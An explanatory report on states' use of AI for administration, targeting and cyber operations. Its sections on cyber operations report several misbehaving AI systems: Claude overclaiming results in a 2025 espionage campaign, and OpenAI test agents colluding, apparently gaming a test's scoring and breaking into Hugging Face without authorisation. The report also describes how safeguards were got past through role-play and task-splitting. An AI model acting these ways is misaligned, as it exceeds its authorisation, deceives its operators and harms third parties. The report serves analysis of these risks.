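The Pentagon has opened AI to almost everyone who does its office work. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a portal for commercial models, for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. After six months the portal had 1.5 million users, about half the intended audience, though that figure doesn't distinguish people who tried it once from those who rely on it daily. The portal began with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that it added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. The Pentagon has cleared all three for sensitive but unclassified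 data, so staff can't use the portal for classified reports.

The military version of ChatGPT is for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Users can set up a version for a repeated task, such as filling in travel forms. This work is drafting, and so is writing software code, which the same models can also do.

The Pentagon is moving logistics onto Maven. Cameron Stanley, its AI chief, said in September 2026 that the department was using Maven for supply chains, force readiness and budgets as well as operations, and that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). Joining these records is useful because a unit that needs a munition also needs an aircraft that can carry it, and maintenance staff need to know which broken aircraft matters most. But a wrong stock count, which used to affect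 only a warehouse, can now end up in a commander's plan.

Classification, the job of deciding what to keep secret, is a harder test. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a memo of 5 October 2026 in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of automated classification to start within six months. The trial will use the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI tools from the Air Force. If the trial succeeds, the system is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all original classification decisions in the department. These decisions are the first rulings that a kind of information needs protection, and only specially designated officials may make them. It is unclear from the quoted phrase whether the AI would make such rulings itself, which would be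 a far greater delegation, or record and apply those that officials make.

The case for automation is strong. An Air Force notice describes hundreds of officials working with outdated programs, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At one minute a page, one person working full time would need about 1,300 years to clear it. But software that wrongly released one page in 1,000 would release 140,000 pages that nobody could take back.

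Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that misclassifying the vast majority of the information probably wouldn't matter much, because it isn't sensitive enough. He worries more about errors being made faster, about allies with weaker security, and about an adversary who pieces together a secret from documents that are harmless on their own. The last risk is hard to reduce by making the software more accurate, because each decision may be right. A sensible trial would therefore let the AI raise or lower a classification provisionally, and require a person to approve every release.

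### Data on a state's own citizens

Phone locations, purchases and public posts that are harmless on their own may also reveal someone's religion, illnesses and political friends when combined. Until recently, a government that held such data on millions of people could afford enough analysts to examine only a few of them closely. In the invented intercepts example, AI cut the cost of reading one message from 20 units to 0.1. The same budget then covers 200 times as many messages, so a shortage of analysts no longer protects people's privacy.

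The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over this, among other issues. The company wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon demanded access for all "lawful purposes". The dispute kept Anthropic's model, Claude, off GenAI.mil, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Vincent reports that a federal judge called the department's actions "illegal and baseless" in August 2026.

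Officials reasonably argue that a supplier should not decide how a government uses its tools. Ellis said the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain it. Existing rules also restrict the agencies. Whitworth said, "We don't spy on Americans, period." He said NGA uses commercial images of the United States only in particular cases, such as when the disaster agency asks for help after a hurricane. His interviewer replied that the approval process did not sound like much protection.

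The disagreement is largely about which step intrudes on people's privacy. One view is that the intrusion happens when an agency collects data, so rules on collection are enough and AI only makes lawful work easier. The other is that it happens when someone assembles the data into a profile of a person, so an agency can intrude on millions of people without collecting anything new. The second view seems more convincing now that assembly is so easy. A supplier's contract is still a weak safeguard, because an agency that dislikes the terms can buy another model, and the CIA is already looking to use several suppliers. A law limiting what agencies may do with data they already hold would bind them whichever model they used.

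## How is AI used to plan operations and choose targets?

The Maven Smart System, which American analysts use to combine intelligence, is also the main software US commanders use to choose targets. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said in September 2026 that it had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A month later the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Many of these users presumably work on supplies or budgets and have no part in targeting, so the growth in users is a poor measure of how much AI is used to choose targets.

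### From sensor data to a strike

Suppose a US commander wants to destroy a missile launcher that an enemy has hidden near a town. Maven first gathers data that might reveal it, such as satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. The system combines more than 150 data inputs, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Some target records are very old. The official source for US target lists and no-strike lists is still MIDB, a 1980s database that people often have to update by hand, according to an earlier Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Its replacement is years late.

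Image-recognition software then marks and labels objects. Maven identifies roughly 60% of objects correctly, according to Defense Department data cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show how many errors are missed launchers and how many are trucks labelled as launchers, which could get the drivers killed. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

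The launcher becomes a target only when someone nominates it, which requires ranking it against other targets and having a legal basis for attacking it. Military Times reports that Maven uses Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, a source familiar with Claude's military use described a smaller role, saying that Claude mainly sifts and summarises intelligence reports and that people drive the targeting process. If Military Times is right, lawyers start from an AI-drafted argument for the strike, and the military is delegating much more to Claude than summarising reports.

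Maven also recommends weapons. Planners call this the weapon-target assignment problem. Let V be the value of destroying a target and p the chance that a given weapon destroys it. With one weapon per target, the planner looks for the pairing with the highest total of:

V × p

Say the launcher is worth 10 and a fuel depot 6. Missile A has a 90% chance of destroying the launcher and an 80% chance of destroying the depot, while missile B has 80% and 20%. Sending the better missile at the more important target gives an expected value of 9 + 1.2 = 10.2, but the opposite pairing gives 8 + 4.8 = 12.8. With ten missiles and ten targets there are over 3.6 million pairings, so software has a clear advantage. The difficult part is deciding what a launcher is worth and how much to subtract for each civilian the strike would probably kill. If the planner enters zero for civilians, their deaths won't affect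 which pairing the software picks.

Intelligence analysts, lawyers and commanders traditionally review a proposed strike before a crew launches it. Maven now comes after the first intelligence inputs and before these reviews. US doctrine holds the commander responsible for the decision but makes target vetting, a check on the underlying intelligence, optional.

After the strike, someone has to judge whether the launcher needs another attack. The CBS News analyst Aaron McLean says algorithms now assess damage almost instantly. This fast assessment is much better at identifying launchers that survived than at detecting civilian deaths, because an image can show a collapsed roof without showing who was under it.

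### What agents add

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced the Agent Network, a project to link AI agents with commanders and their staffs. According to *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026), the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for a commander within seconds. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists the Pacific, Southern and European Commands as partners and "predictive targeting" among the first uses. Predictive targeting might mean proposing a strike on the road the launcher will probably use next.

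AI agents can start work without waiting for a request. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), from the company Scale AI, describes a system in which a crude sensor that detects something odd immediately sends a better sensor to look. Scale AI also wants agents to run thousands of simulations overnight to test a commander's plan. These are a supplier's descriptions of what it is building, so they are weak evidence of what works.

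Better evidence comes from US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo. During the war with Iran, its specialists built about 33 AI tools in two weeks, all connected to Maven, according to an official cited in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. One tool summarised the last 24 hours of aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken four or five people hours. The command also used AI agents to assess airfields after Spain blocked access. About half of the tools were still in use months later. Nobody has independently checked these figures, but work like summarising cargo flights should pass the delegation test easily.

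Choosing targets is harder, partly because errors accumulate from one step to the next. If an agent takes five steps and gets each right 95% of the time, all five will be right only about 77% of the time. A commander who sees only the final option can't easily tell which step went wrong. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* describes a case in which the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship. An AI system with access to intercepted signals and public data had led analysts to believe, wrongly, that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

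The Pentagon is also preparing to give such systems more freedom to act. In April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. The new text envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. In the terms used earlier, AI would move from acting after approval to acting under supervision. The doctrine also suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, though it warns against over-reliance on AI. Asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official's statement and the doctrine can both be true, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine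 describes a possible future.

### Claims from the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Officials and commentators have since credited AI with an unprecedented pace of attack, but their figures measure different things.

| Claim | Who makes it | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours | The Washington Post, relayed by Military Times | Over 42 |
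| About 1,000 potential targets processed a day, most of them struck | Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, to CBS News | 42 |
| 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief | 14 |
| 1,000 recommendations from Maven | Reports of the system's capacity | 1,000 |

If US forces had struck just over half of 1,000 targets a day for 38 days, they would have hit more than 19,000. Montgomery's figure therefore conflicts with Stanley's unless it covers only the most intense days. None of the claims shows how many targets AI nominated. The Washington Post credited Maven with hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, which suggests that other planning supplied some of the 1,000 targets. Stanley said only that Maven helped. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign,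 confirmed that his staff used AI to process large amounts of information and said that people made the final decisions.

Another common claim is that about 20 people using Maven can do targeting work that once took 2,000. It comes from US Army exercises, in which the 18th Airborne Corps compared itself with the targeting staff of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This claim and the 1,000 recommendations an hour are separate reports and may not describe one operation. Combining them still shows what such a pace would demand of reviewers:

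20 reviewers × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 recommendations = 72 seconds each

If two people had to examine each recommendation, each person could spend only 36 seconds on it. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1,000 recommendations would require about 167 people.

The pace in Iran was much slower than the headline rate of 1,000 targets an hour. Twenty reviewers working around the clock could have spent about 29 minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets. Planners had also prepared many of those targets before the war began, which further reduced the time pressure. However, more time would not necessarily have prevented the campaign's worst known mistake.

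### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 it had its own entrances and walls separating it from the compound. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes to the site in a system that was not connected to MIDB. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected MIDB.

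Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that the site entered Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility and emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of listing targets from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Central Command vetted targets before the war, so the vetting either missed the school or did not cover it.

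Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials also blamed people for feeding the system outdated data. They are probably right about where the error began, but Maven still passed it on, and the officials who described the inquiry listed over-reliance on AI among the causes.

CBS News could not verify whether anyone used Claude in planning the strike on the school, and no public evidence shows that an AI system decided on its own to attack it. The Pentagon has not released its report, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to delay it until after the elections at the earliest. The findings about AI therefore rest on anonymous accounts. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable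 grounds to believe that this strike and another the same day in Lamerd, which killed 22 people, were war crimes. Its findings, summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, are not binding.

### Israel's systems in Gaza

Israel used AI for targeting on a large scale before the war with Iran. Its military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Mother Jones. The most detailed accounts come from Yuval Abraham, a journalist at the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. His *'A mass assassination factory'* (2023) describes the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, had said that the military once found 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new technology produced 100 in a day.

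Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024) describes a system that, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The officers said that a check of a sample had found Lavender right in about 90% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. The officers also said the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

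The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine every target independently. The denial and the claims it disputes differ less than they appear to. A database that ranks people for an analyst is formally decision support, but if the analyst spends 20 seconds on each name, the ranking comes close to determining the decision.

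In December 2024 a New York Times investigation found that an Israeli order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians per strike. Under such an order, even a perfectly accurate targeting system would have led to many civilian deaths. The investigation supports what Abraham's sources said about the rules, but not necessarily their claims about the Lavender software. Nobody outside the Israeli military has been able to audit Lavender, so its reported error rate still depends on the officers' account.

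### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is good reason to doubt it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, while others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to report an event, its users noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without an aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, users followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

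If reviewers accepted wrong targets as often as those students accepted wrong advice, they would catch only 35% of the AI's errors. In the earlier invented targeting example, delegation was worthwhile only if reviewers caught at least about 59%.

*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) tested a decision closer to a military one. Participants briefly saw images, judged whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion. Participants usually reversed their judgment when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to 50%, no better than guessing.

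Experience with AI may help people avoid relying on it too much. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. An armed force that has just given tens of thousands of people access to a new system probably has many users who know only a little about AI.

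None of these experiments used trained officers choosing real targets, so their percentages can't be applied directly to a military headquarters. But they suggest that adding a person is a weak safeguard unless that person has independent evidence. The reported failure at Minab resembles the first kind of error in the flying experiment, where people didn't look for a problem because the machine hadn't alerted them to one.

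### Does AI targeting reduce civilian harm?

Supporters argue that AI can find mistakes people miss. It can compare a target with new images, no-strike lists and public maps, and it doesn't get tired. For example, the school in Minab had a website and was active on social media, so a simple automated search might well have found it. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. AI could also match weapons to targets better, which could let a commander use a smaller bomb.

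Critics answer that faster targeting leads to more strikes, and that old data and automation bias then spread the same mistakes more widely. The total depends on two quantities:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × average deaths per strike

Suppose a force makes 100 strikes a week and kills an average of 0.5 civilians per strike, or 50 a week. If AI halves the deaths per strike but lets the force make 300 strikes a week, the weekly total rises to 75. A faster campaign may also end the war sooner, so it is fairer to compare deaths over the whole war, but nobody can observe how long the same war would have lasted without AI.

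There is little evidence on actual harm, and what exists does not favour the supporters. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose when the US military introduced AI there. Its companion article in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), concludes that there is no evidence AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. But this does not prove that AI caused the increase. In 2017, the year Maven began, Washington also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia, which could have raised the number of deaths by itself. The software has also changed a great deal since then.

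A good test would compare civilian deaths per strike on similar targets, with and without AI, and count the total number of strikes separately. Outsiders could run this test only if the Pentagon released its strike records. Until then, the claim that AI targeting protects civilians is unproven, and critics have the stronger case about how armed forces have used it so far. Faster software could have freed staff to check targets more carefully, but the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one before the war, and nobody from the team reviewed the school. At the first day's pace, one person working around the clock would have had about 86 seconds to review each target.

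## What do states hand to AI in cyber operations?

States use cyber operations to protect their own networks (defence), copy information from other people's networks (espionage), and disrupt or destroy systems (sabotage). Governments talk most openly about using AI for defence. The most extensive delegation to AI on public record is in espionage. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state reportedly left 80–90% of the hands-on work to AI agents. There is no comparable public account of a state leaving sabotage to AI.

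### Why cyber work suits early delegation

Cyber work has most of the properties that make a task easy to delegate. It is wholly digital, skilled staff are scarce, and results are often easy to check, because a test attack can show whether a repair to a program works. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent that cut one US Army cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to the officer whose team built it.

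Copies of an agent can also work in parallel. If each copy succeeds with probability p, and k copies work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If ten copies of a model each have a 30% chance of success and fail independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. Running many copies suits defenders who search their own software for flaws, since failed attempts use only computing time. Spies also have to avoid attention. If each attempt has a 10% chance of alerting the victim, ten attempts have a 65% chance of doing so.

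Sabotage is harder to delegate. A commander may want a radar station to fail on a particular night without cutting power to the hospital next door. Nobody can fully test such an attack without a replica of the target, and the damage may be irreversible. In terms of the earlier test, an error causes a much larger loss and a checker is less likely to catch it.

### How capable are the models?

The best public evidence comes from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. The paper applies the time-horizon method to tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it was estimated to succeed 80%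 of the time on tasks that take a human expert that long.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. With a doubling time of D months, the horizon grows over t months by a factor of:

2^(t/D)

Growth is about 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the tests no longer showed where it would fail.

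AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack. In one of them, The Last Ones, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a newer version of the same model had finished it in 6 of 10. A restraint agreement that counted only new model releases would have missed that improvement.

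AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder test in December, on a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI gave the models a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20.

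The attacks were also quick and cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports a time of just over five hours, probably the newer model's fastest run. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

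However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no passwords. AISI nevertheless calls its results a minimum, because better tools or a larger budget could improve them. That description is reasonable for a network without defenders, but the test can't show how the models would do against a good security team.

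Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the test in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

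OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra a "Critical" cyber rating in September, the top level on its own risk scale. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test using security challenges on real software and hardware, supports the view that Astra was a large advance. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", so a Critical rating doesn't mean that a model can do everything the best human hackers can.

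### Defence

Finding software flaws is probably the cyber task that states delegate to AI most freely. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says the company provides its cyber models to NATO, to the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, and to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine uses them to protect civilian infrastructure. In a review of 27 software projects with models from OpenAI and others, the projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine. That figure doesn't measure how many flaws the models missed.

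Poland's national response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of a widely used brand of router. People directed the search and tested the findings on real devices. The manufacturer's fixes then blocked attacks the team had already observed. The team delegated only a first draft of the work to the models, which suggested flaws for experts to confirm before anyone changed the software.

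NATO's use has reached 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in a month, about as many as 4,100 typical GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy would use. The figure shows that NATO relies heavily on the models, but it does not measure how much safer its networks have become.

Since April 2026, US Army Cyber Command has been building AI agents to fill whole roles in a human cyber team. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said they would help to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network", according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He also said that all their work still had a human in the loop. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that the agents first train in a sandbox (a closed test environment) and that Eubank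 wants to loosen their restrictions gradually.

The Army has not decided whether an agent may respond to an attack without approval. Its Project Griffin is meant to produce agents that deal with threats so that a person "doesn't have to get on keyboard instantly". Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, justified the project by imagining thousands of autonomous attacks at once. If a person needed five minutes for each alert, 1,000 alerts would take 83 hours. But an agent that mistakes normal traffic for an attack could cut off a unit during an operation. The Army could reduce that risk by letting agents isolate a single computer, which a person can easily reconnect, while requiring approval to shut down a whole network.

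Britain's plans are larger. GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, is building an AI-powered national cyber defence that may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. At AISI's February rate, the length of cyber task that models can complete would double about 13 times in that period. The trend can't be relied on to last that long, but the system's designers also can't assume that attackers will be only as capable as they are today.

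### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

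People chose the targets and approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final choice of data to take. Between these decisions, the agents worked largely by themselves. In one example, agents spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. The group therefore combined two degrees of delegation, action after approval and action alone.

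In that example, the person did between 1% and 14% of the work, measured by time. Anthropic estimates 10–20% for the whole campaign but doesn't explain how it measured effort. The estimate is plausible because people also had to set up the system and choose targets. But the percentage understates the role of people, since choosing a ministry to spy on takes a minute and matters more than hours of sorting files.

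Outsiders also have little to check, because Anthropic names no victims and publishes neither technical traces nor its evidence for blaming China. It could see only what the group did with Claude. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful, and argues in the same document that defenders need them. But some of its findings are unflattering. Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the group had to check its results. The general picture is credible, but Claude's exact share of the work and the attribution to China depend on Anthropic's word.

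Later reports suggest that attackers of many kinds now work in a similar way. The NCSC has seen a marked rise since September 2026 in attacks that connect AI models to ordinary hacking tools, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses faster, more persistently and at lower cost. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC says it doesn't expect AI to fundamentally change what hostile actors want. For espionage, this probably means the same services will pursue the same kinds of secrets in many more places.

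### Sabotage

Most public statements about AI-run sabotage are forecasts. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that the NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states. IBTimes UK describes a narrower prediction that AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, is often the work of criminals.

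In November 2026 a cyberattack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools appeared to have made the attack possible. The government has not named the attackers or the tools, so the attack is not evidence that a state has delegated sabotage to AI.

States also have a selfish reason to keep sabotage under close control. Scharre told Rodriguez about Conficker, a worm that spread across the internet in several versions, all designed by people, and asked whether future malware might adapt by itself. Such malware would be harder to remove, but also harder for its owner to predict, and it could spread from an enemy's network to an ally's or back to the owner's.

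### Access to restricted models

Companies limit access to their strongest cyber models, so states have to negotiate for them. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the main US signals intelligence service, has a key role in a voluntary government programme for testing models. States can also lose access they already have. Two months earlier, parts of the agency had lost the use of Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

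If a company won't supply a state with its model, the state can try to get past the model's safeguards. The group in the 2025 campaign got around Claude's by posing as security testers and dividing the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in a set of tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, a state that tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, which should make repeated attempts harder.

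A state without access to the leading closed models can also wait for open-weight models to catch up, since anyone can download those and run them without the developer's permission. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Restricting access may therefore give defenders a useful head start, but it would probably last months rather than years.

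### Would agents stay within authorised targets?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which were being tested on their cyber abilities, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without authorisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

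Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during AISI tests. An agent told to obtain a document might likewise break into a neutral country's telephone company if that helped it get the document. Commanders therefore can't rely on instructions alone to keep agents to authorised targets.

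Eubank says that none of his agents has strayed, and credits a tight framework of restrictions. That is encouraging, but they have worked in a sandbox and on the Army's own network. Even a force that had run 300 missions without a violation could have a true violation rate as high as about 1%, which would mean ten violations in the next 1,000 missions.

Technical barriers are more reliable than instructions, but they are easiest to build when an agent can stay inside its own side's network, as a defensive agent can. A spying agent has to enter foreign networks, so its owner can't simply disconnect it from the outside world. The owner could block every address that isn't on an approved list, but the list may be wrong, and one computer may serve both a target and a hospital. Requiring human approval before an agent enters each new network would help, but it would sacrifice some of the speed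 that made delegation attractive.

Between rivals, an unintended intrusion could be very dangerous. Suppose one state sends AI agents to copy a rival's diplomatic messages, and they stray into the network that carries its missile warnings. The rival can see that someone has entered, but not why, because spying and sabotage require much the same access. It may conclude that an attack is coming. The first state might not know what its agents have done. Hugging Face disclosed the 11–13 July attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. During a similar delay in a crisis, a hotline would be of little use, because the state at fault would deny responsibility and believe it was telling the truth.

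Scharre points out that stock exchanges can halt trading when automated systems cause a crash, but that war has no equivalent. A state can at least build a way to stop its own AI agents and keep records of what they do. Those records would help it explain an accident to a rival, if the rival believed them.

### Why UN norms have restrained little espionage

In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, which the General Assembly endorsed. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage other countries' critical infrastructure in breach of international law, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. None bans espionage as such, and its legal status is unsettled. The norms also predate AI agents. A state whose AI agent damaged a power grid without orders could argue that it had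 not acted intentionally or knowingly.

Even a clear ban would be difficult to enforce, because identifying the attacker takes time. Investigators often recognise a group by the tools it has written. The 2025 campaign relied mostly on freely available security tools, which leave fewer such clues. If many intelligence services also use the same few AI models, their methods may become harder to tell apart. A victim that does identify the attacker may have to reveal its intelligence sources to prove it.

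A ban on the tools would hurt defenders as well. The search that helped the Polish team protect routers could have helped a spy break into them, and engineers need to know how an attack works to test whether they have stopped it. The norms encourage states to report the flaws they find, but a state can instead keep a flaw secret and use it. Outsiders who know that a state runs a large programme to find flaws can't tell from that whether it reports them or keeps them secret.

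Limits on effects are more practical than limits on tools. If a cyberattack shuts down a hospital, the victim knows something has happened, even if proving who was responsible takes months. Successful espionage disrupts nothing, so the victim may never know that another state has broken a rule.

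## How far do weapons and nuclear forces leave decisions to machines?

Some armed drones in Ukraine now finish an attack after their pilots have lost contact with them. In the best-documented cases, a person has already picked the target and software only steers the final approach. Missile defences go further and can fire without waiting for human approval. Most nuclear-armed states have promised that people will decide on any launch, but the promises are much less clear about the steps before that decision, such as judging whether an attack is under way.

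### Jamming and the last stretch of a drone's flight

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone watches its camera picture over a radio link and steers by sending commands back. A jammer drowns out those commands with noise on the same frequencies. In open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so if both transmitters are equally powerful, the jammer's signal at the drone is stronger than the pilot's by a factor of:

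(distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

Suppose a pilot flies a drone at a vehicle 10 km away that carries a jammer. Halfway there, the drone receives the pilot's signal and the jammer's signal at equal strength. With 1 km to go, the jammer's signal is 81 times as strong as the pilot's, and with 100 metres to go it is about 9,800 times as strong. The link therefore tends to fail just before impact, so onboard guidance that works for only a few seconds can be enough to complete the attack.

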